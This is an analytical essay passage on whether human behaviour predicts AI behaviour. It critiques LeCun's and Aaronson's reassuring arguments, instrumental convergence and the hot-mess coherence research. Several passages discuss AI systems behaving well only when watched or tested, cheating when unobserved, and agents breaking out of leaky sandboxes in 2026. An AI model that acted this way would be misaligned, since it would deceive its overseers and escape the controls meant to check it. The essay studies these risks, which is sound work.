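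Someone measures n people and uses their average as a forecast of the average for a new kind of AI. The forecast can go wrong in three independent ways, and their variances add up:

- The people in the sample may differ from humans in general, which contributes σ²/n.
- Humans may differ from the overall average of all kinds, which contributes τ².
- The new AI may differ from that overall average too, which contributes another τ².

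variance of the forecast error = σ²/n + 2τ²

Only the first term shrinks as the sample grows. With σ = τ = 1, the variance is 2.01 for 100 people and 2.0001 for 10,000. Meeting a hundred times as many people therefore reduces the variance by only about half of one per cent, and measuring everyone alive would still leave it just above 2.

If different kinds of mind hardly differed, knowing people would help a great deal to predict an AI's behaviour. With τ = 0.1, the variance falls from 0.03 for 100 people to about 0.02 for 10,000, so the forecast is fairly precise. The value of the sample therefore depends mainly on τ, which nobody can learn from people alone. Everyone in the sample belongs to the same kind, so the differences among them reflect σ. Similarly, measuring the temperature on every street in Oslo would not show how much cities differ from one another. Two people can therefore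 agree about every fact of human behaviour and still disagree completely about what to expect from an AI, because one believes τ is small and the other believes it is large.

Adding more kinds would help much more than adding more people. With k kinds and n members of each, the variance becomes τ² + τ²/k + σ²/(kn). If σ = τ = 1, ten members from each of ten kinds give a variance of 1.11, compared with about 2 for 10,000 humans, and the spread of the ten averages can also be used to estimate τ. Other animals could serve as some of the kinds, but evolution produced them all, so they may differ less from one another than from a system that engineers trained. Separately trained AI models are more relevant, though copies of one model increase only n.

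The formula assumes that humans and the new AI are independent draws from the range of possible kinds, but they may not be. If learning from human writing makes an AI's traits resemble human ones, the averages for humans and the AI will tend to lie on the same side of the overall average. With a correlation of ρ between them, the last term becomes 2τ²(1 − ρ). When τ = 1, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it from 2 to 0.2. Such a correlation is the most promising basis for reasoning from people to AI, but estimating ρ requires evidence about AI systems, including how far language models resemble people.

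### Three questions about any comparison

The theory of analogy and the calculation both suggest asking three things about a regularity among people before applying it to an AI.

1. What causes the trait in people?
2. Would the AI have that cause?
3. Does the AI lie within the range where people observed the regularity?

Some human limits easily pass all three. No forecaster can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon six months from now, because tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow until they make any such forecast unreliable. An AI would be forecasting the same atmosphere, so it should have much the same difficulty, even if it has little in common with a human forecaster. Greater intelligence might improve forecasts somewhat, but it would not stop the disturbances from growing.

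Other regularities fail at the second question because their cause in people is absent in AI. Accountants make more mistakes after fifteen hours at their desks because they get tired. An AI has no body that needs sleep, so the accountants' experience is no reason to expect its arithmetic to be worse at midnight.

Many of the traits that matter for AI risk have several possible causes. A colleague may keep promises out of affection, from habit, or for fear of losing a reputation. An AI might have something like one of these causes and not the others, and its training might supply a cause that people lack. The AI may therefore share only some of the colleague's reasons for keeping promises, or nobody may know yet whether it shares any. If nobody knows, the colleague's behavior hardly changes what we should expect of the AI.

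If an AI lacks something that causes a trait in people, there is one less reason to expect that trait in the AI, but it could still have the trait for other reasons. An AI without human ambition might still seek power because power would help it achieve its other goals, and an AI without human sympathy could behave considerately if its training rewarded consideration.

An analogy can fail on the third question even when the cause is the same. Engineers use a rule named after Osborne Reynolds to estimate how fast a gas in a pipe loses heat to the walls. The gas loses momentum to the walls through friction by much the same process. *The Material Theory of Induction* gives the rule as f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. The rule is useful because friction is easy to measure and heat transfer is not. But it holds only approximately for gases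 in turbulent flow, and it fails for smooth flow and for liquids even when their flow is turbulent. Engineers found these limits by measurement, and could not have found them by counting the similarities between heat and momentum.

People's experience of other people also covers a limited range. The cleverest person in an office still needs colleagues, can be in only one place at a time and lives under the same laws as everyone else. A pattern that holds between average and brilliant employees might continue far beyond the human range, level off or reverse. Office workers also rarely see how people behave when absolute power is within reach.

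Researchers can sometimes extend the range over which a regularity has been tested in steps. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans showed that it was an effective painkiller. AI developers can likewise test a regularity on successively more capable models. The step to a system that could outwit its testers is harder, because such a system might recognize the test and behave well only during it.

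### Disputes over the outside view

People who disagree about AI often accuse each other of choosing a convenient reference class. Much of the argument has been about the "outside view", a term from psychology for forecasting from the record of similar cases while ignoring the details of the current one. For example, if someone has finished their Christmas shopping on 23 December every year for a decade, that record is a better guide to when they will finish this year than their plan to finish early.

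The economist Robin Hanson applied the idea by grouping AI with earlier transformations such as farming and industry. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky replied that grouping such different things already depends on beliefs about what causes what. Someone with other beliefs will group them differently, so he wanted those beliefs stated openly.

Hanson's *Abstraction, Not Analogy* argues that likeness always depends on the purpose of the comparison. Comparing a hammer with a mask because they have similar colours and textures is superficial for someone who has to carry the hammer, but colour and texture are what matter to someone choosing what to hang on a wall. Hanson is right, and his point is compatible with Yudkowsky's. If the purpose is to predict how fast AI will change the economy, we still need to know why farming and industry spread at the speed they did and whether AI would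 face the same limits.

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky also objected to people announcing the outside view as if it ended the discussion, which he thinks is justified only when something like a series of replicated experiments has directly settled the matter. He has suggested elsewhere that the method works when there are a dozen past examples that differ from the new case no more than they differ from one another. Past Christmases meet that condition. It matters because, as the calculation above shows, a dozen varied examples reveal how much cases differ. Nobody has proposed a class of examples for superintelligence that clearly meets it.

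By 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had concluded that the term "outside view" was doing harm. His *Taboo "Outside View"*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists what people had come to mean by it, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a supposed bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. People were using the good reputation of reference classes to support other methods that had not earned it.

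Kokotajlo recommended that people name the method they are using. He kept "analogy" on his list of methods, describing it as something like a reference class with lower standards, since the sample can be small and the similarities weak. By that standard, nearly all comparisons between AI and colleagues are analogies. He also quoted someone who claimed that any attempt to understand the arrival of human-level AI must use the outside view, because nobody has ever seen it happen. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many such arrivals.

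### Whether to give up comparisons altogether

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2024 that people should largely stop relying on analogies about AI risk. He cited well-known speakers who had compared AI to a superior alien species, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. He accepted that such comparisons can explain an idea or convey how someone pictures it, but objected that listeners mistake them for arguments, and that speakers often intend this. The audience comes away with a vivid, detailed picture of how AI will behave, although nothing in the comparison supports the details.

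Barnett's best evidence is how easily a speaker could swap in a different example. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but tear off its owner's face when grown. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a gentle upbringing can fail, but not that failure is likely for AI. Barnett thought a speaker who wants to show that should look for every relevant example, including the unwelcome ones, and count the outcomes.

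Some readers defended the chimpanzee example as a useful warning that appearances can deceive. Others pointed out that Barnett's own expectation, which he called a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, also assumes that the future will resemble something familiar. This is a fair point, but it is more a reason to state the assumptions than a defense of the chimpanzee example. Barnett's criticism applies just as much to reassuring stories. Huang mentioned his contented engineers, but he could instead have mentioned able executives who pushed out the founders of their companies.

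*But AI is Different* (2026) criticises the opposite habit of dismissing every comparison. It describes exchanges in which a sceptic offers a precedent and a worried person replies that AI is different. For example, the sceptic might say that humans could control AI because rulers controlled coerced populations for thousands of years. The worried person replies that slaves had broadly human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If the sceptic says that a shortage of computing power will slow AI's improvement of itself, the worried person replies that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it. The post argues that an unspecified future system can always differ in whatever way the argument needs, so no evidence can count against the claim. It argues that this premise is why some informed people put the risk at 1% and others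 at 50%.

A bare statement that AI is different deserves this criticism, because it could be used against any precedent, reassuring or alarming. For example, someone who uses it to dismiss the anecdote about Huang's engineers cannot then cite the one about the clever bully.

The post's second argument is weaker because some predictions are easier than explanations. The argument is that scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to economic output, so armchair predictions about AI should do even worse. But anyone can predict that a glass dropped on a stone floor will break, while few could work out afterwards why each piece landed where it did. In a reply under the post, an AI agent called Luci adds that if people cannot know that AI is unlike every precedent, they cannot know which precedent it fits either. Luci reasonably concludes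 that great uncertainty with so much at stake calls for caution, though how much depends on what people would have to give up for it.

In reply, one commenter on the post accepts that the history of other technologies is a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but sees no alternative to conceptual reasoning about whether powerful AI would disempower humanity. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence makes a related point by comparing the rules of evidence in science to those in court. A court will ignore rumours about where a suspect was, even though a sensible person might give them some weight. Science is similarly strict, so it often reaches the truth later than some individuals do. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, long before most scientists took the danger seriously. But his calculation used known physics and measurements,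 so his success supports careful models more than it supports reasoning without data.

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing-list exchange, one participant suggested testing claims of this kind as a group by collecting past predictions of events that were supposedly unlike anything before, then counting how many came true and how soon. Another objected that if the right reference class isn't immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call the result an outside view. A count might still be a useful check on overconfidence, but it would group the atomic bomb with many failed predictions of doomsday and could not show which of them AI resembles.

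A more promising answer is to say which cause is different, because that can often be tested. Suppose someone argues that employees behave honestly because they fear being caught, and that an AI without this fear will not follow the human pattern. Researchers can give AI systems the same task, with reason to think they are being watched in one condition and unobserved in the other, and compare how often they cheat. If cheating rates are equally low in both conditions across many separately trained models, the argument is much weaker for systems of that kind. If cheating rises sharply when the systems think they are unobserved, the honesty of human colleagues is a weaker reason to trust an AI.

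## The argument that clever people do not seek power

Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of this argument. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both now warn about AI risk. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. In early 2024 the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo asked him why he had called the idea that AI threatens human existence "preposterous". LeCun answered that people assume an intelligent system must want to take control, which he said is false even among humans. He was sure that Perrigo knew plenty of brilliant problem-solvers who had "no desire to be anyone's boss", and he counted himself among them.

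Those acquaintances supply only the first of the argument's four steps:

1. The cleverest people one knows do not want to rule others.
2. The wish to dominate comes from drives that evolved in social species, and not from intelligence.
3. AI did not evolve, so it will lack those drives unless someone builds them in, which nobody sensible will do.
4. AI will therefore not seek power, however clever it becomes.

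LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued for the middle steps in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and offspring, but that it no more creates this drive than horns do. In a later social media post, reported in The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, LeCun concluded that humans would remain the "apex species" after AI surpassed them. He also compared AI to clever staff who don't want their leader's job, which is a separate argument about management.

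He still holds this view. ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports him telling an Indian audience that machines will desire domination only if people hardwire it into them, and "Of course, we won't do that." A headline from October 2026 reads *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In Seoul that month he gave a different reason not to worry. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that progress comes gradually. That reason would weaken as AI improved, whereas the argument about drives is meant to hold even for superintelligence, which LeCun expects to arrive eventually.

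### Intelligence and the wish to lead

LeCun told Perrigo that the smartest people do not want to dominate others, but also that the desire to dominate is "not correlated with intelligence at all". With no correlation, the smartest people would want power as often as everyone else. If 5% of people had a strong urge to dominate, about 50 of the 1,000 cleverest would have it too, and they could plan better than most of the others who share it. The first step is reassuring only if clever people want power less than other people do.

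LeCun's acquaintances are weak evidence that clever people do not seek power. He has spent his career among scientists, and someone who wanted power above all would more likely have gone into politics or finance. LeCun and Zador make a broader claim in Scientific American, that people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest among us. But the smartest people are rare in any large group. If the cleverest 1% were twice as likely as everyone else to seek power, they would still make up only about 2% of the people seeking it.

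LeCun also cites Einstein. CoinGeek quotes LeCun as telling the Financial Times that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful. But many people want power and never get it, so Einstein's lack of power doesn't show that he didn't want it. The inference works only if clever people who want power usually get it, and in that case an AI that wanted power would be even more dangerous.

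*Motivation to lead* (Badura, Grijalva and colleagues, 2020) provides more systematic evidence about the wish to lead. It combined 1,154 results from 100 studies and found three kinds of motivation, which are only modestly correlated. Some people enjoy leading and see themselves as leaders, some feel a duty to lead, and some are willing to lead without weighing the disadvantages to themselves. People with more of any of these kinds were generally more likely to become leaders and to lead well. The paper's model included cognitive ability as a background factor, alongside gender, personality, past experience of leading and confidence in one's own leadership, and motivation to lead partly explained how these factors were related to leadership.

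This is some evidence against LeCun's "at all", although such a relationship can be weak and differ between the three kinds of motivation. It is not evidence that brilliant people crave power, because agreeing to run a department is very different from wanting to dominate people. The finding most relevant to AI is that people take charge for different reasons, and only one of the three kinds of motivation involves enjoying it.

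LeCun himself seems to have acquired some power without any urge to dominate. He has no desire to be anyone's boss, yet in a conversation published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes how he tried to run Meta's research laboratory by hiring the best people, pointing them in a good direction and getting out of their way. Presumably he took such posts because they helped him advance the research he believed in.

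### Drives that come from evolution

Both sides partly agree on the second step. Zador and LeCun wrote that intelligence provides the means to achieve a goal, not the goal itself, so in AI it "can serve whatever goals we set for it". This is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which people who worry about AI also accept. The two sides disagree about how reliably developers can set the goals and whether gaining power is one of the means of achieving them.

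The animal examples are less simple than LeCun suggested to Perrigo. He said that orangutans have no drive to dominate because they are not social animals and it would be useless to them. But he and Zador wrote that male orangutans sometimes fight over females, and that male elephants, which live in looser groups than females do, often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. They concluded that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Their examples also fit a simpler pattern, in which animals fight over things that only one of them can have. Animals don't need to live in a hierarchy to fight for this reason, and an AI might not need to either.

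When LeCun brought up orangutans, Perrigo replied, "That's why humans are the dominant species, not orangutans." The reply oversimplifies a little, since human cooperation and technology probably mattered more than any urge to dominate apes. But the example of orangutans is not reassuring, because people have destroyed much of their forest for timber and palm oil, even though hardly any of those people wanted to rule over them.

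The psychologist Steven Pinker has used the point about evolution to explain why people fear AI. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he wrote that stories of AI catastrophe project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He said that people who predict catastrophe rarely consider that AI might develop along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. LeCun similarly said in India that people expect a superintelligence to dominate because humans are the only intelligent creatures they know.

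The charge of projecting human psychology onto machines is fair against anyone who expects a machine to want conquest because ambitious men do. It doesn't apply to Bostrom, who used the example of the bug-eyed monster to warn against this mistake and whose pi-calculating AI has no human desires. People who offer reassurance also make the mistake if they expect a superintelligence to resemble a modest scientist.

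The third step depends on AI having no substitute for evolution. *The Selfish Machine* quotes Zador and LeCun's claim that AI never went through natural selection, then questions whether this is reassuring. Developers do select among AI systems, since they drop versions that perform badly and build on the others. Because people choose which versions to keep, the process is more like dog breeding than natural selection, and breeders have produced both gentle retrievers and fighting dogs. Training on human writing might also pass on some human ambition, depending on how closely models come to resemble the people who wrote it. Neither point shows that AI will have a drive to dominate, but together they make its absence less certain than LeCun suggests.

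### Power without a taste for it

If the first three steps are right and AI has no drive to dominate, the fourth still doesn't follow, because power is useful even to agents that take no pleasure in it. This is known as instrumental convergence. Parlons Futur quotes Stuart Russell's reply to LeCun that a machine told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

Russell added that the machine would kill anyone who threatened it on the way to the coffee, because it must counter any risk to the coffee. This is a much stronger claim, and it holds only for a machine that cares about nothing but the coffee. A machine that also had other goals could decline to kill for coffee, just as Thorstad declines to rob banks.

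In an online discussion of LeCun's "apex species" post, one participant made the same objection from personal experience. He said that he had been chief executive of several companies and had never wanted to dominate anyone, only to do a good job and reach the goals he had promised his shareholders. He thought that most people who pursue money and power do so as a means to something else. Another participant pointed out that people have no instinct to poison the ants in their homes and mostly don't enjoy it, but do it quite effectively.

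The chief executive's story is also an anecdote, told by one person about his own motives, and people tend to see their own motives too favorably. But it is meant to support a weaker claim than LeCun's, which is only that someone can seek a powerful position without wanting to dominate.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects the objection. According to the summary of *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a version of his essay published by Human Progress, instrumental convergence treats AI too much like an evolved organism. Properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control, the summary adds, so they need not develop ambitions of their own. The first point fails because Russell's coffee machine needs only a goal and some ability to plan, and neither has to come from evolution. The second point is a better answer. A machine whose goal was "fetch the coffee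 unless someone tells you to stop" would have much less reason to resist being stopped, if its developers had managed to give it exactly that goal.

LeCun has answered Russell in much the same way. In a 2019 exchange he said that the danger belonged to a fantasy world in which people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them crude objectives without safeguards. This answer moves the dispute from drives to safeguards. Both men think that a powerful AI needs safeguards, but they disagree about how hard it will be to make ones that work, and examples of clever people who lack ambition don't help to settle that.

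### Designing AI to be submissive

Perrigo also objected during the interview. He granted that the smartest people are not usually in charge, but said that "the people with the urge to dominate" do end up in power. If one brilliant person in a hundred wants to rule, the brilliant people in government will mostly come from that minority, and the other 99's lack of interest in power will not restrain them. The same could be true of AI systems.

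LeCun answered that people will set the goals of AI systems, which will be "subservient to us". He said that building in a goal to dominate would be stupid and that nobody would buy the result. Customers probably would reject an AI that openly tried to dominate its owner, but they do want agents that persist with a task and find ways around obstacles, and a system could learn to get around human controls in the same way. Developers also don't write goals directly into today's language models. They train a model, test how it behaves and train it again. LeCun is working on a different kind of system, one that learns how the physical world works, and ThePrint reports that he expects it to be more controllable than a language model. His confidence may be more justified for that design than for the systems already in use.

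Recent incidents somewhat weaken the comparison with docile colleagues. After AI agents went out of bounds in 2026, LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). A leak explains how the agents could get out, but not why they did. A colleague who respects the rules stays out of a private office even when the door is unlocked. The agents may have been trying only to finish their tasks, with no wish to dominate anyone, but that is the possibility that worried Russell.

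Perrigo also asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate gave an AI the same goal. LeCun said that smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do with people. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns almost anywhere. When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI. The comparison with police holds only if the good systems are stronger than the bad ones and really are good. If developers train both with similar methods, the supposedly good systems may have the same hidden flaws as the bad ones.

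He ended by saying that the question is whether there is a way for AI to go right, not whether there are ways for it to go wrong. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that there is a way for it to go right, but they disagree about how likely developers are to find it.

### The brilliant roommate

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words, the software developer Maciej Cegłowski described a roommate who was the smartest person he had ever met. Between smoking sessions, "all he did was lie around and play World of Warcraft", a video game. Cegłowski concluded that an intelligent agent need not want to improve itself or conquer the galaxy, and that an AI might do very little except persuade people to bring it brownies.

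LeCun's clever people work hard at science but don't want to be in charge, whereas the roommate seems to have had hardly any ambition. He is a valid counterexample to the claim that every intelligent agent will strive for more, but he is weak evidence about how many AI systems will, because companies build AI to do work. Developers would retrain or replace a model that did no work, so an AI trained to complete long tasks will probably not share whatever made the roommate idle.

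A better argument from the anecdote is that an agent that wants only a few brownies can get them without taking over anything, so it has little use for more power. This kind of safety comes from having modest wants that are easy to satisfy. An AI could in principle have such wants and still work hard, but the anecdote doesn't show how to build one.

Cegłowski also argued that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations. He thought that an AI devoted to paperclips would probably write poems or argue online about them instead of destroying the world. This is a guess about how intelligence affects the pursuit of goals, and researchers have since tried to test a similar idea.

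### Whether cleverer minds are more of a "hot mess"

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) began with the everyday observation that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet pursue inconsistent goals and constantly sabotage themselves. An AI that takes over the world to pursue one goal would have to be far more coherent than humans are. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the "hot mess" theory.

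Sohl-Dickstein then collected judgments by a fixed procedure, which people who tell stories about their acquaintances rarely do. Four volunteers listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence. Another six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent set of goals could explain what each one did. The volunteers had backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. He did not tell them his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the entities on both qualities.

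Entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group. This held among living creatures, among organizations and among AI models. Raters judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed greatly about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence in different ways.

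Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. It measured the impressions of 11 people with similar backgrounds, all of whom knew him. He also pointed out that clever creatures might look incoherent only because their plans are harder to follow. A crow may be as consistent as a sea anemone but do many more things that people don't understand. A commenter on Jakub's *Notes on the Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment* added that AI development is very different from the way humans and animals came about, so the pattern may not carry over to AI.

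Even a perfect survey would leave a gap in the argument, because a less coherent agent can still be more powerful. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged this, suggesting that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If the total rises tenfold while the fraction falls by half, the agent becomes five times as effective. Humans would rank as less coherent than simpler animals under the survey's pattern, but that has not protected those animals from humans.

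Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at the AI company Anthropic, was one of the researchers. They gave AI models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 0 if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its answers scatter at random but are right on average. A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would score near 0.

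The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available in the summer of 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly less consistent.

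As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models got larger, their aim at the lowest point improved faster than the steadiness of their movement towards it. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance, as expected in theory, but an agent cannot average over actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

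Hägele and colleagues took this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such a failure would be less hostile than a takeover but still dangerous.

*Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. Because the measure is a ratio, a system that almost never makes mistakes can score as highly incoherent if its few mistakes vary, while a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer scores as perfectly coherent. It also criticizes the paper for emphasizing cases where larger models became less consistent, when in most comparisons by size they became more consistent or stayed the same. One commenter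 added that a good player of a game like poker has to vary their play, which the measure could count as noise.

In their replies, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. They revised their blog post but stood by the finding about longer reasoning, which is by far the strongest part of the work. They also argued that a deceptive system with its own goal would show up in their measure as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

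That is true only if the system misbehaves while someone is measuring it. A system that behaved well in every test and waited for a better opportunity would leave no errors to analyse. The experiments also used tasks with a known right answer, such as a correct option or code that passes its tests, and the researchers believed the training objectives for these tasks were sound. They warned that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, consistent errors could dominate as it becomes more capable.

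## The argument that cleverer people are kinder

Yann LeCun's argument for staying calm about AI depends on intelligence having little to do with what a mind wants. Another reassuring argument, which depends on nearly the opposite, is that intelligence and learning tend to give people better goals, so a mind far cleverer than ours should have better goals still. These arguments conflict, so no one can consistently accept both in full.

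The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this case at length in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), while he was working on safety at OpenAI. Friends who feared that AI would kill everyone kept asking him why he wasn't more frightened.

### Aaronson's two answers

Aaronson said that his first reply was about his feelings. He restated the case for worry in words that a medieval peasant could follow: an alien will soon be far cleverer than we are, it might be plotting to kill us, its friendliness so far proves nothing, and unless we can shackle it we should destroy it. This reminded him of his miserable childhood, when other children bullied him for being clever and school administrators held him back, until he left high school early and started college at 15. When he later met people cleverer than himself, he made a point of befriending and learning from them. Now he felt that his friends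 wanted him to bully an AI that hadn't harmed anyone.

Aaronson expected objections, and wrote that Yudkowsky could easily list at least 30 differences between the two cases. For example, the gap between a school bully and the mathematician Évariste Galois is microscopic compared with the gap between Galois and a superintelligence. Aaronson offered his story only as an emotional answer to an emotional question, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed proof. As evidence, it has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because bullies would have picked on clever children whether or not AI is dangerous.

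Aaronson also argues against the orthogonality thesis. He accepts that a brilliant mind devoted to paperclips could exist, just as there are people with IQs of 180 who live mainly for heroin. But he thinks intelligence and decent goals usually go together unless something separates them. He jokes that he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", since "orthogonal" means "at right angles".

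Aaronson's main evidence is education, which he argues has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He allows for exceptions such as A. Q. Khan, and thinks the world would be better if Khan had never learned to build nuclear weapons. He also finds it odd that the AI in the paperclip story would have to understand moral philosophy better than any human to deceive people so well, yet would never use that understanding to question its own goal. He grants that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

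In the comments under the essay, he narrowed the claim. He wrote that, in his experience, kindliness does not correlate with education or intelligence, but the ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations does. This is more plausible than saying that clever people are kinder, but less reassuring, because someone can judge very well what would be right and then not do it.

Aaronson estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. When a commenter asked how an argument from human experience could make him so confident, he replied that he was far from confident and that his analogies had only lowered his estimate. The commenter answered that one species in which learning and morals go together could not justify anything close to 98% confidence that AI won't destroy civilization. The commenter seems right,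 although Aaronson also had other reasons for his estimate, such as the possibility that AI will remain a tool that can't plot anything.

### The Second World War as a test

Aaronson calls the Second World War a civilization-scale test of the orthogonality thesis. He writes that the professors who became Nazis were mostly mediocrities who resented first-rate colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. The Allies had Szilard, von Neumann, Fermi, Turing and many others. He concludes that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer and more thoughtful people.

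He already knew which side each person had been on when he chose these examples, which makes it easy to find a Nazi's work second-rate. Some of his judgments are also hard to test. He says that Martin Heidegger is exactly the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi, and credits the Allies with all the philosophers who "wrote clearly and made sense". Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, two of Hitler's most prominent supporters in German physics, were resentful, but both had won the Nobel Prize, so it is hard to call them mediocre.

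Aaronson names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as "two of the only exceptions". Jordan joined the Nazi party in 1933. Heisenberg never joined, but he stayed in Germany and worked on its wartime nuclear research, and historians still disagree about his intentions. In 1925 the two had worked out the first full version of quantum mechanics with Max Born, who left Germany in 1933 after the new regime suspended him from his post because of his Jewish ancestry. Three collaborators are too few to establish a rate, but nobody picked them for their politics, and their lives don't suggest that brilliance decided which side a scientist ended up on.

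Born's case also points to a larger problem with the test. Many of the scientists on Aaronson's list were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they could not have chosen the Nazi side whatever their moral views. Germany lost them because it persecuted them. This supports the claim that persecuting clever people hurts a country's war effort, but it isn't evidence that cleverness makes people good.

One commenter noted that the Red Army did most of the fighting against Germany, for a dictator who had purged intellectuals on an enormous scale. Another listed brilliant people who did terrible things, including Fritz Haber, the chemist who developed poison gas for Germany in the First World War, and the engineers whose rockets were built by concentration camp prisoners. Aaronson replied that the good side had better scientists, who built better weapons. That may help explain who won, but the engineers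 were still very able people who were willing to use slave labour.

There are difficult cases on the Allied side too. John von Neumann, perhaps the quickest mind on Aaronson's list, favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. A much-quoted remark attributed to him in 1950 is "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" Bertrand Russell, whom Aaronson also names, argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Neither man need have been cruel, since someone sure that nuclear war was coming might sincerely think an early one would kill fewer people. But von Neumann's case shows that a brilliant person on the more moral side could still reason his way to an attack that would have killed huge numbers of people. A superintelligence that reasoned like this would be very dangerous even if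 it meant well.

### Intelligence and the dark triad

Researchers have measured a set of traits close to unkindness, called the dark triad, in much larger groups of people. The three traits are Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate others), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), and psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness, and a lack of remorse).

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) compared two opposite hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that very intelligent people are more likely to exploit others, perhaps because they are better at avoiding the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed in more respectable ways. Across 48 samples with 10,313 participants, the average correlations between intelligence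 and the Dark Triad traits were between −.05 and .03. A correlation of .05 accounts for only 0.25% of the variation between people, so the data supported neither hypothesis.

Machiavellianism rose slightly with intelligence among students (.08) and fell slightly among other adults (−.04). O'Boyle and colleagues suspected that the link might be much stronger in jobs where success depends on handling people. They left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, and nearly all the studies came from the United States and Canada. They also warned that manipulative people may not describe themselves honestly on questionnaires.

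A later meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, covered 143 studies and included offenders. It again found no significant correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism (.02, with 1,901 participants) or narcissism (.02, with 2,634). For psychopathy, the correlation was −.075 (with 34,253). That link came mainly from the impulsive, thrill-seeking and criminal side of psychopathy. Superficial charm and manipulation, which matter more for an AI that might deceive people, had no relation to intelligence.

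A correlation of −.075 is so small that cleverness would be only a slight reason to trust someone. If intelligence and psychopathy both follow a bell curve, a person with an IQ of 130 has about a 7.6% chance of being in the most psychopathic tenth of the population, compared with 10% for people in general.

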